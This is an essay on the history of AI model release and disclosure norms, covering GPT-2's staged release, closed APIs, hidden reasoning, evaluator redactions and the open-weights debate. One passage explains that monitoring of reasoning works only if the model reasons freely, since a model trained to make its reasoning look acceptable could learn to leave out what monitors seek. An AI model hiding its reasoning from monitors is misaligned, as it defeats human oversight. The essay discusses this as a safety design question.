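The day after the February announcement, Howard estimated that another organisation could reproduce the full model in a month on rented computers for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with some trial and error. He expected that nobody would succeed for at least a couple of months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model.

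Later that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University replicated GPT-2. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. They released their weights publicly so that other researchers could use and improve them. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* puts the value of the computing at about $50,000, which matches Howard's first figure.

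Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, also trained a full-size model and announced that he would release it, but then changed his mind. In an *Addendum* to his explanation, he conceded that his copy was imperfect but thought that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better one. Releasing it would also have undermined his message that the field needed norms for such decisions.

Several organisations followed OpenAI's example. Rebecca Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" and listed some of them:

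- The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large version of Grover, a model that could both write and detect fake news. Crootof reports that they did so partly because of OpenAI's argument.
- Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, limited its release of a chatbot, described how people could misuse it, and suggested ways to recognise deceptive chatbots.
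- AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, because this was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2".

Grover is the clearest case of copying. Its developers used the same form of release within about three months and accepted some of OpenAI's reasoning. AI21 copied the form more than the reasoning. Its small version matched the size of models that were already public, which might explain why that version was safe to release, but not why the larger one was unsafe.

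OpenAI's example persuaded some developers, but others did not have to follow it. In September 2019 Salesforce, a business software company, instead published the complete weights of CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2. The chip company Nvidia had already trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters.

### The case against withholding

The Brown group's success supported the simplest objection, that the delay was futile. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for work that others could replicate so easily, though it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI wanted to gain time and had never claimed that it could prevent replication. About six months passed before anyone published a full-size copy. OpenAI's critics were largely right that the delay was futile, whereas Szilard's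 opponents had probably been wrong to say the same of secrecy in 1939.

Others thought the delay hurt defenders more than attackers. Howard observed that a price of $100,000 would stop small organisations but not a foreign government that wanted to influence an election, which he considered the most likely threat. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown researchers, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by similar models. OpenAI's own detection results support him. The argument that openness improves security later became central to the case for open weights.

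EFF was especially worried about academic research. Google had published its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier, and other researchers had already built a great deal on it. Private laboratories had commercial reasons to keep their work secret, and EFF thought a culture of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. If a respected laboratory withheld its model, others might conclude that this was acceptable.

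OpenAI partly answered this by sharing the full model with its partners. Crootof thought such sharing reduced the advantage that secrecy gives large institutions. But only a few groups got access, and OpenAI chose them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Outside researchers might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

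#### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many language researchers suspected that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to make it sound more impressive. The company had let a few journalists, but not academics, try the full model before the announcement, and some alarming headlines followed. The EFF also complained that OpenAI had published only a list of possible harms, without rigorously assessing any of them. VentureBeat reported the accusation that this was a publicity stunt alongside the news that OpenAI had given up its purely non-profit status in March and recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

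Clark replied that the AI community would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. If none existed, he told MIT Technology Review, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". The Allen Institute had followed OpenAI's approach with Grover. Its head, Oren Etzioni, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI's motives are not clear from its conduct. Giving journalists the first look was a poor way to begin a cautious release, and it made suspicion of those motives reasonable. But a company that only wanted to protect a product would probably not have given away the whole model nine months later. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 that concern about misuse could become an excuse for protecting a company's competitive position. They asked anyone who withheld work to state the reasons publicly so that others could evaluate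 them. OpenAI did state its reasons, although EFF was right that it offered little evidence for them in February.

### What researchers thought of review

The loudest critics may not have been typical. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers from 16 September to 13 October 2019, between OpenAI's third and final releases. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey.

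Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", though only 20 percent agreed strongly. The question described this as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing a piece of work. A researcher could support such discussions and still believe that OpenAI should have released GPT-2 at once.

In the same survey, 84 percent of respondents said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model, the lowest figure for any part of a project. Respondents thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, training data and models. By the distinction Merton's work suggests, publishing methods was a firm norm in AI research, while publishing trained models was closer to a habit. OpenAI had mostly departed from the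 habit, which may be why a minority could be so indignant about GPT-2 without turning the whole field against withholding a model.

These results do not show that GPT-2 changed anyone's mind, because the researchers had not answered the same questions before February. Only 17 percent of those contacted responded, and people who already cared about AI safety were more likely to favour review. Still, the idea had enough support that in 2020 NeurIPS, a major conference and one of the two in the survey, began requiring authors to submit statements about the impact of their work. That year it also rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advisers had reviewed them.

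### Nine months without visible harm

By November, most of the reasons for withholding the full model had weakened. OpenAI still feared deceptive text, but Cornell's ratings suggested that the full model would add little to what the 774-million-parameter version could already do. OpenAI no longer had to guess how soon others could reproduce the model, because Brown had published a copy. OpenAI had extended access to its own version from its staff and a few journalists to the four research partners, but anyone could now download Brown's.

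By August, OpenAI had also made the condition for ending the restriction clearer. In February it had offered only a discussion after six months. Now it planned to release the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind, and neither did.

Other developers released larger models during those months, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer prevent much misuse. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". This was a small case of drift, because the delay continued after its main reason had weakened and a different one had replaced it. But OpenAI was open about the change, and it had called the decision an experiment from the beginning.

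The staged release did not settle whether GPT-2 was dangerous. The lack of visible harm shows that nobody abused the smaller versions heavily or carelessly enough for people looking for abuse to notice. Brown released a model as large as the full GPT-2 about two months before OpenAI's last release, and it was freely available, so OpenAI's caution cannot be the only reason that no harm was visible.

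Hidden misuse is much harder to rule out. Readers do not recognise successful disinformation, and the available detectors were not accurate enough to search for it across the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. No one can say what would have happened if it had released everything in February. Little visible misuse over nine months could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that the delay gave people enough warning.

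The lack of visible misuse during the delay is also weak evidence about later systems. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently, which GPT-2 often failed to do. Clark took a similar view when he looked back on the decision in 2024, after he had moved to Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be wrong about when. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

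## Did holding back for safety turn into holding back for business?

Two accounts differ on whether developers kept withholding their models after GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, staged release did not catch on, and developers instead released models with safeguards. They had people attack a model before launch, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and published a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards. In the second account, developers still withheld their models through structured access, which let customers use the models but not copy them.

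GPT-3, OpenAI's next language model, fits both accounts. OpenAI set out to let many more people use it than had tried the full GPT-2 before that model's release, so The Decoder is right about use. But OpenAI did not give those people the weights, which supports the second account, about the model itself. Neither account explains why developers withheld the weights, and later much more.

### GPT-3 as a paid service

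In May 2020 OpenAI published a research paper on GPT-3 that gave its size (175 billion parameters), its design and the mix of text it had learned from. In June it opened an API, a service through which a customer's software could send text to the model and get a continuation back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering this instead of the weights:

1. Selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts".
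2. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations except large companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller ones could afford a service.
3. OpenAI could respond to misuse by restricting access, which it could not do after publishing a model.

Only the third reason is about safety, and it is a good one. Before a customer's application launched, OpenAI reviewed who would use it and how freely they could generate text. OpenAI could also cut off anyone who used the model for spam or harassment. In comments to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers who were using two later models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI could not have stopped them if they had been running their own copies. This supports the argument for control, although OpenAI had also said that its models gave such hackers only limited help.

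The second reason doesn't justify withholding the weights, since OpenAI could have released them and still offered a service. The first reason does depend on withholding them, because anyone with the weights could have sold the same service, but it is a business reason, even if some of the money paid for safety research.

In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its investor, for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). The licence was consistent with restricting access to prevent misuse, because Microsoft could police its customers too. But preventing misuse cannot explain why Microsoft got the licence and another careful company did not. Academics had to apply for access, and OpenAI, which had tens of thousands of applicants, started with what it called "a very limited number".

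OpenAI explicitly connected the API to GPT-2, explaining that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is public. It also kept part of the staged release approach by starting with a private trial and planning to "broaden access over time". But OpenAI had eventually published the full GPT-2 model, and it named no condition under which it would publish GPT-3. In July 2022 an international group of researchers released the weights of BLOOM, a model of about the same size as GPT-3. BLOOM was weaker, but its release reduced how much misuse OpenAI could prevent by withholding an ageing model, while the commercial reason for withholding it still applied in full.

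### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

OpenAI withheld the GPT-3 model but explained how it worked. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, however, omitted the model's size and design, the hardware and amount of computing, the training method and how OpenAI had assembled the data. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

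Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for holding back details of GPT-4. The model had taken almost the whole company a long time to build, he said, and many others wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become a more important reason as models became more powerful. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in the past.

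Safety could justify withholding the training method, because publishing it might help someone build a similar model without safeguards. Safety is a much weaker reason to withhold the data sources, because a list of the books and websites OpenAI used would be more useful to a copyright owner than to someone writing phishing emails.

OpenAI did have a broader safety argument. In the GPT-4 system card, it worried about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", meaning that companies might skip precautions to keep up with each other. If racing is dangerous, so is anything that helps a competitor catch up, and keeping trade secrets becomes a safety measure. The argument is coherent, but it can justify withholding almost anything a competitor would want. OpenAI also sold access to GPT-4 from the day it announced the model, which probably did more to hurry its competitors than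 publishing the number of parameters would have.

The system card supports The Decoder's account. OpenAI described GPT-4's dangerous behaviour at length, including harmful answers that early versions gave and later ones refused to give. OpenAI was now telling the public more about a model's risks and less about how it had made the model.

### Hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Users saw only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI said it made this choice after considering "user experience", "competitive advantage" and the possibility of monitoring the model's reasoning.

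The safety reason was that OpenAI hoped to read the full reasoning for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the model reasons freely. If OpenAI trained the reasoning to look acceptable, the model might learn to leave out whatever the monitors were looking for. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the reasoning to follow its content rules, and did not want to show users the unfiltered text.

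This is a reasonable case for hiding raw reasoning from ordinary users, but it does not explain why the reasoning was also hidden from outside researchers, who could have tested whether it was a reliable guide to what the model would do. The commercial reason applies to researchers too. A competitor can cheaply acquire some of a better model's abilities by training its own model on the better model's written reasoning, a technique called distillation.

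The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite course in January 2025, when it published the weights of a reasoning model, R1, and showed users its reasoning in full. OpenAI made its summaries more detailed the next month but still hid the original text. Also in February, Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while warning that attackers might use it to learn how to get past the model's safeguards. In May it began summarising the longer chains of reasoning in its Claude 4 models, and Google switched to summaries for Gemini the same month. Anthropic's instructions for developers said summaries help by "preventing misuse", which could mean stopping either attackers or competitors.

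Anthropic and Google thus adopted OpenAI's form of release within about eight months. They may have copied it, but each had its own reason to fear distillation, and that would have been enough to lead them to the same choice.

### Attempts to write general norms

While companies made these choices one at a time, others tried to write rules for the whole field. The most ambitious attempt came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. After consulting AI researchers, it published six recommendations for individual researchers, heads of research, and conferences and journals.

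The project also listed ways to release risky work. Authors could announce a publication date in advance, wait for a particular event such as a rival's coming close to the same result, or set a date for reconsidering. To protect their claim to a discovery, they could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code that would later prove they had already written it. For the same purpose, the physicists of 1939 had wanted journals to record the date they received a paper. These methods would have given a restriction an end, or at least a review date. OpenAI attached nothing of the kind to GPT-3's weights or GPT-4's design.

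The Partnership on AI identified early on the risk that a company might adopt an overly strict release policy "to protect intellectual property under the guise of social responsibility". It suggested that a pool of outside experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, could advise on difficult decisions. But the Partnership had no power over companies, and it recognised that a strict review process might drive researchers to employers without one.

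Conferences had more power, because researchers need to publish. NeurIPS began requiring impact statements in 2020 but replaced them in 2021 with a checklist, which includes a question about whether the paper discusses possible harms. Later versions also include one about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. The requirement is now milder, since a few lines anywhere in the paper can serve as the discussion of harms.

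A conference can impose rules only on people who submit papers. OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS in 2020, in a paper with a long discussion of its social effects. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report itself, so no conference reviewer could ask for the missing details. Once companies no longer needed to publish papers about their most powerful models, the norms for papers had much less influence over those models.

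Later guidance dealt more with products. In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint recommendations for offering language models responsibly, such as setting and enforcing rules for customers. In October 2023 the Partnership on AI published guidance advising companies that release large models to start with restricted access for the most advanced ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already doing this.

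### Measuring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the best available measure of the trend. It scores companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each thing a company discloses. In the first edition, 32 indicators covered how the company built its model, including data, labour and computing; 33 covered the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks; and 35 covered how the company distributed the model and what effects it had.

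| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | 14 |

The rise in 2024 was partly due to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to send reports, which led companies to disclose some things for the first time. The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret because the researchers revised the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored several companies for the first time. The scores therefore don't establish that companies disclosed nearly a third less than before, or that the field had returned to its 2023 level.

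The scores for individual indicators are more informative. In 2025, companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and how people used their models after release. Safety could plausibly justify secrecy about some details of computing, which might help a competitor or a hostile government, but it is a much less plausible reason to withhold general figures on use. The first edition also scored companies on whether they disclosed what they paid the workers who labelled their data and how much energy training consumed, neither of which would help a criminal.

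IBM scored 95 points in 2025, so a company can sell models and still disclose nearly everything on the list, though IBM was not competing to build the most powerful ones. A company can also let anyone download its models while saying little about how it made them. Meta and the French company Mistral had both published the weights of many models, but Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

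More basically, the index does not distinguish between motives, since a company gets no point for withheld information whether it was protecting the public or its profits. It also does not measure whether disclosures are useful or complete.

### Secrecy about the speed of progress

By 2026, some of the most important undisclosed information was about how much AI was speeding up AI research. If models help build better models, progress might become too fast for anyone to keep it safe. The public therefore has an interest in knowing how fast a company is moving, as do its competitors.

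The sharpest conflict between those interests came with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. For about 11 weeks, from August to October, Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and thought AI was probably the main reason. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team agreed on this estimate but would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier one.

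METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping its rivals move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

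With GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI feared what the public might do with the model, whereas in 2026 Anthropic feared what other developers might do with information about its research. The argument about racing in the GPT-4 system card connects the two fears. Companies kept withholding while the harm they feared changed, which is drift in the sense used here, even though the newer fear may be just as reasonable.

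#### The case for the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other laboratories how to go faster. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. A company that believes progress is dangerously fast has a good reason, apart from any commercial interest, not to publish instructions for speeding it up.

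That defence is strongest for the details of how Anthropic trains its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. The defence probably covers some of that analysis too, because a competitor who knew where Anthropic expected obstacles would know where to spend money.

Protecting secrets from competitors does not explain everything that Anthropic kept from the public that year. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version added that the overall speedup had plausibly exceeded twofold. Publishing that sentence would have shown the public that Anthropic was less sure than it sounded, while giving competitors almost no help in going faster. In its *Review of the "Risks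 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version understated the overall acceleration, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

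#### What outside assessors can see

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would not make some safety-relevant information public because the information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. To address this, it would give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their reasoning.

METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not address whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its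 own risk assessors have, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), although it can still require redactions.

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in mid-November. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

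These arrangements come close to the pool of confidential experts that the Partnership on AI had suggested. They make it harder for a company to disguise a business secret as a safety measure, because someone outside the company has seen the secret and can object. But they do not let other scientists check the assessors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, made this objection before the assessment appeared. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so auditors have no established standard to apply. Researchers would first have to develop one, and they cannot do that if they must trust the private judgment of a few people.

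Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress ask to see the full version. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it depends on them for access, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data during the assessment.

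## How did open release become a norm of its own?

Cryptographers have long held that secrecy about a system's design is a poor way to protect it. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. A published design that many experts have tried and failed to break deserves more trust than one only its makers have seen. The cryptographers who won the freedom to publish code had relied on this kind of testing. Software engineers adopted the principle and dismissed relying on secrecy as "security through obscurity". In 2019 some AI researchers used the same argument to defend publishing their models.

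### The 90-day deadline

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw first tells the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) and publishes the details after the vendor has released a fix, called a patch. Originally the vendor chose the timing. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding unknown flaws, reports that the company's researchers worked this way for more than a decade, but that many patches took over six months and some never came. Meanwhile, attackers could discover the same flaws.

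Google created the team in 2014. The team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, and would then publish the details even if no patch existed. Other organisations already had deadlines. Google (2015) cited 45 days at CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security problems, 90 days at Yahoo, and 120 days at ZDI, which buys flaws from researchers. Google called its own deadline "middle-of-the-road", extended the policy to the rest of the company, and invited other researchers to use it "verbatim".

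By 2020 most researchers either coordinated with the vendor or gave it at least 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Project Zero Tests New Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* calls the 90 days standard practice and credits Project Zero with popularising it. Some policies copied Project Zero's very closely. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a vendor close to a fix and only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using, both figures that Project Zero had used. Anthropic's main deadline was also 90 days until it announced a change in November 2026.

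Project Zero's record supports its deadline. Of 2,131 flaws, it had published only 95 without a patch by July 2025. The team argues that those 95 gave attackers little help, because a single flaw is usually only part of a working attack and anyone able to build the rest could find another flaw. These are the team's own figures, and it acknowledges that some vendors fixed the flaws it reported at the expense of flaws reported without a deadline.

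#### Why the deadline is getting shorter

In November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team therefore also dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed for users to install a patch, because the wait created "a false sense of secrecy".

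Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January. Anthropic explained that the old norms had assumed that people fixed software at human speed and that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw. Both organisations checked the original reasons for the deadlines and changed them when those reasons no longer supported them, which is the opposite of drift. They disagree about when to publish after a patch, though, and Anthropic will still wait 30 days before releasing full technical details.

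The shorter deadlines will be hard on maintainers. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 629. It had also let its own deadline pass, leaving some serious flaws unpublished more than 90 days after reporting them. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps because vendors warned that a sudden change could expose users to unfixed flaws.

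### Whom does publication help?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, asked whether publishing a result helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. They warned AI researchers not to assume that publishing practices that work for software flaws would also work for AI research.

Publication most helps attackers who could use a result but could not have discovered it. A well-funded government laboratory may not need the paper, and an amateur may not be able to follow it. Defenders also benefit more if they could not have found the result themselves, but how much they benefit depends on whether a remedy exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to get it to everyone at risk.

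Software flaws do well on these tests. A patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed computer security's disclosure norm in a field where repairs were far more expensive. Uranium enrichment is the extreme case, because publishing a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

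Shevlane and Dafoe thought many uses of AI were closer to locks than to software. AI can imitate people, so the weakness it exploits is often an ordinary social practice. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and a software patch can't fix that. Detectors might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them. In some cases the main defender would be a company like Facebook, which could probably make the discovery itself and so would learn little from the publication.

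They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helped in "a significant fraction of cases". They did not count other benefits of openness, such as faster science, so this was not a general argument for secrecy.

They also found that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether the reasons still applied. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce published its own model, CTRL, he still argued for release, but now on the grounds that such models were dangerous and researchers therefore needed access to them, as in information security. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate GPT-2 at Brown University, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of about a month common for software flaws.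 A month is often long enough for a vendor to write a patch, but GPT-2 had no vendor who could write one, as EFF had objected.

#### The case for open models

Supporters of open models reply that critics should look at marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what a wrongdoer could already do with a search engine or a closed model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk of most of the misuses people feared. That July a US Commerce Department agency also found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

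Supporters also point out that defenders can stop an attack at a later stage, for instance by screening DNA orders. They value open models for reasons besides security. Outside researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and customers who can run models themselves depend less on a few large companies.

Marginal risk is a fair test for a single release but a poor one for a norm, because small steps can add up. Rappert noted this problem in journals' reviews of individual papers. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question suits a prominent release better because other developers may copy the decision.

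Another problem with applying the argument from cryptography to AI models is that nobody can read billions of parameters the way programmers read source code. Programmers can sometimes find flaws just by reading published code. Open weights let outsiders run many more tests, but those tests can still miss a flaw.

### From Stable Diffusion to gpt-oss

Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, when OpenAI was still admitting people to its own, DALL-E 2, from a waiting list. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said he trusted the public more than a central authority to control such a powerful technology. OpenAI dropped its waiting list about five weeks later. It credited better safeguards, though competition may also have played a part.

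Stability's licence prohibited harmful uses, but the company could not see what people did on their own computers. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using openly available image models to make child sexual abuse images. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about this kind of harm because developers could not patch copies that offenders already had.

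Meta was more cautious in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that barred commercial use. Meta said it wanted to help those who lacked the computing power to train such models. About a week later, someone leaked the weights online.

In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. The leak may have made this decision easier, since restricting the first model had failed so quickly, but Meta gave other reasons. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said openness would help more developers build on the model. He also said it would improve safety because more people could find and fix problems, which was almost the same as the argument from computer security.

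A year later, when Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg was franker about the business case. Meta did not make money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's technology. He also doubted that closed models would keep the technology from China, because its spies could steal the models.

#### The response to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that allowed almost any use, including training other models on its output. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer the year before that secrecy gave a company only a temporary lead, and that openness earned respect and attracted talented people.

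R1 had much more influence as an example than as a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. But 11 days after R1's release, when asked about publishing weights, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". That July, the US government's AI Action Plan called for leading open models "founded on American values", partly because such models could become standards around the world.

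On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Altman said he wanted the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. The form of the release, its timing and Altman's earlier remark suggest that OpenAI was following DeepSeek and Meta. But commercial pressure could also explain the decision, because OpenAI had nothing to offer customers who wanted to run a language model on their own machines.

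OpenAI did not treat openness as a sufficient reason to release gpt-oss. It postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests, and Altman pointed out that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what existing open models could do. Although they had tested for the worst case, the second finding was again about marginal risk, and a later developer could compare its own model with gpt-oss in the same way.

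### Open models in late 2026

By the second half of 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it was running out of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that giving the model away might still make sense because other companies could run K3 on their own computers and spread it much further than Moonshot could. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism".

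According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot launched the model as a paid service on 23 October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. It kept that promise. Moonshot thus set an end date for its restriction, which OpenAI never did for GPT-3.

Two Western companies also published large models that autumn. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon (2026) said that customers wanted the control that open weights gave them to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Amazon can profit from Ergo without keeping the weights secret because it rents out computers to run it. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, quotes an executive at Presidio, an Amazon partner, who thought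 the release "reaffirms" the industry's direction.

#### How far behind are they?

For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of benchmarks and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open model | Developer | Days behind at release |
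|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo (2026) | Amazon | 175 |

The lag has not shrunk steadily, and it grows between releases. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. In September, a Mozilla report had put Chinese open models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

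A single figure also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Amazon found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 78 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 percent. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 73 percent, Ergo 21 percent and Kimi 13 percent. Amazon kept those tasks out of Ergo's training data, so they may be a better guide than public tests to how the models handle unfamiliar work, though Amazon chose them.

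The lag is a rough estimate of how soon others could reproduce a closed model. If a company withholds the weights of a leading model, it can expect one with similar overall scores to be available for download in about three months. The company may have much longer if the harm it fears depends on long, independent work.

### The House report on Chinese models

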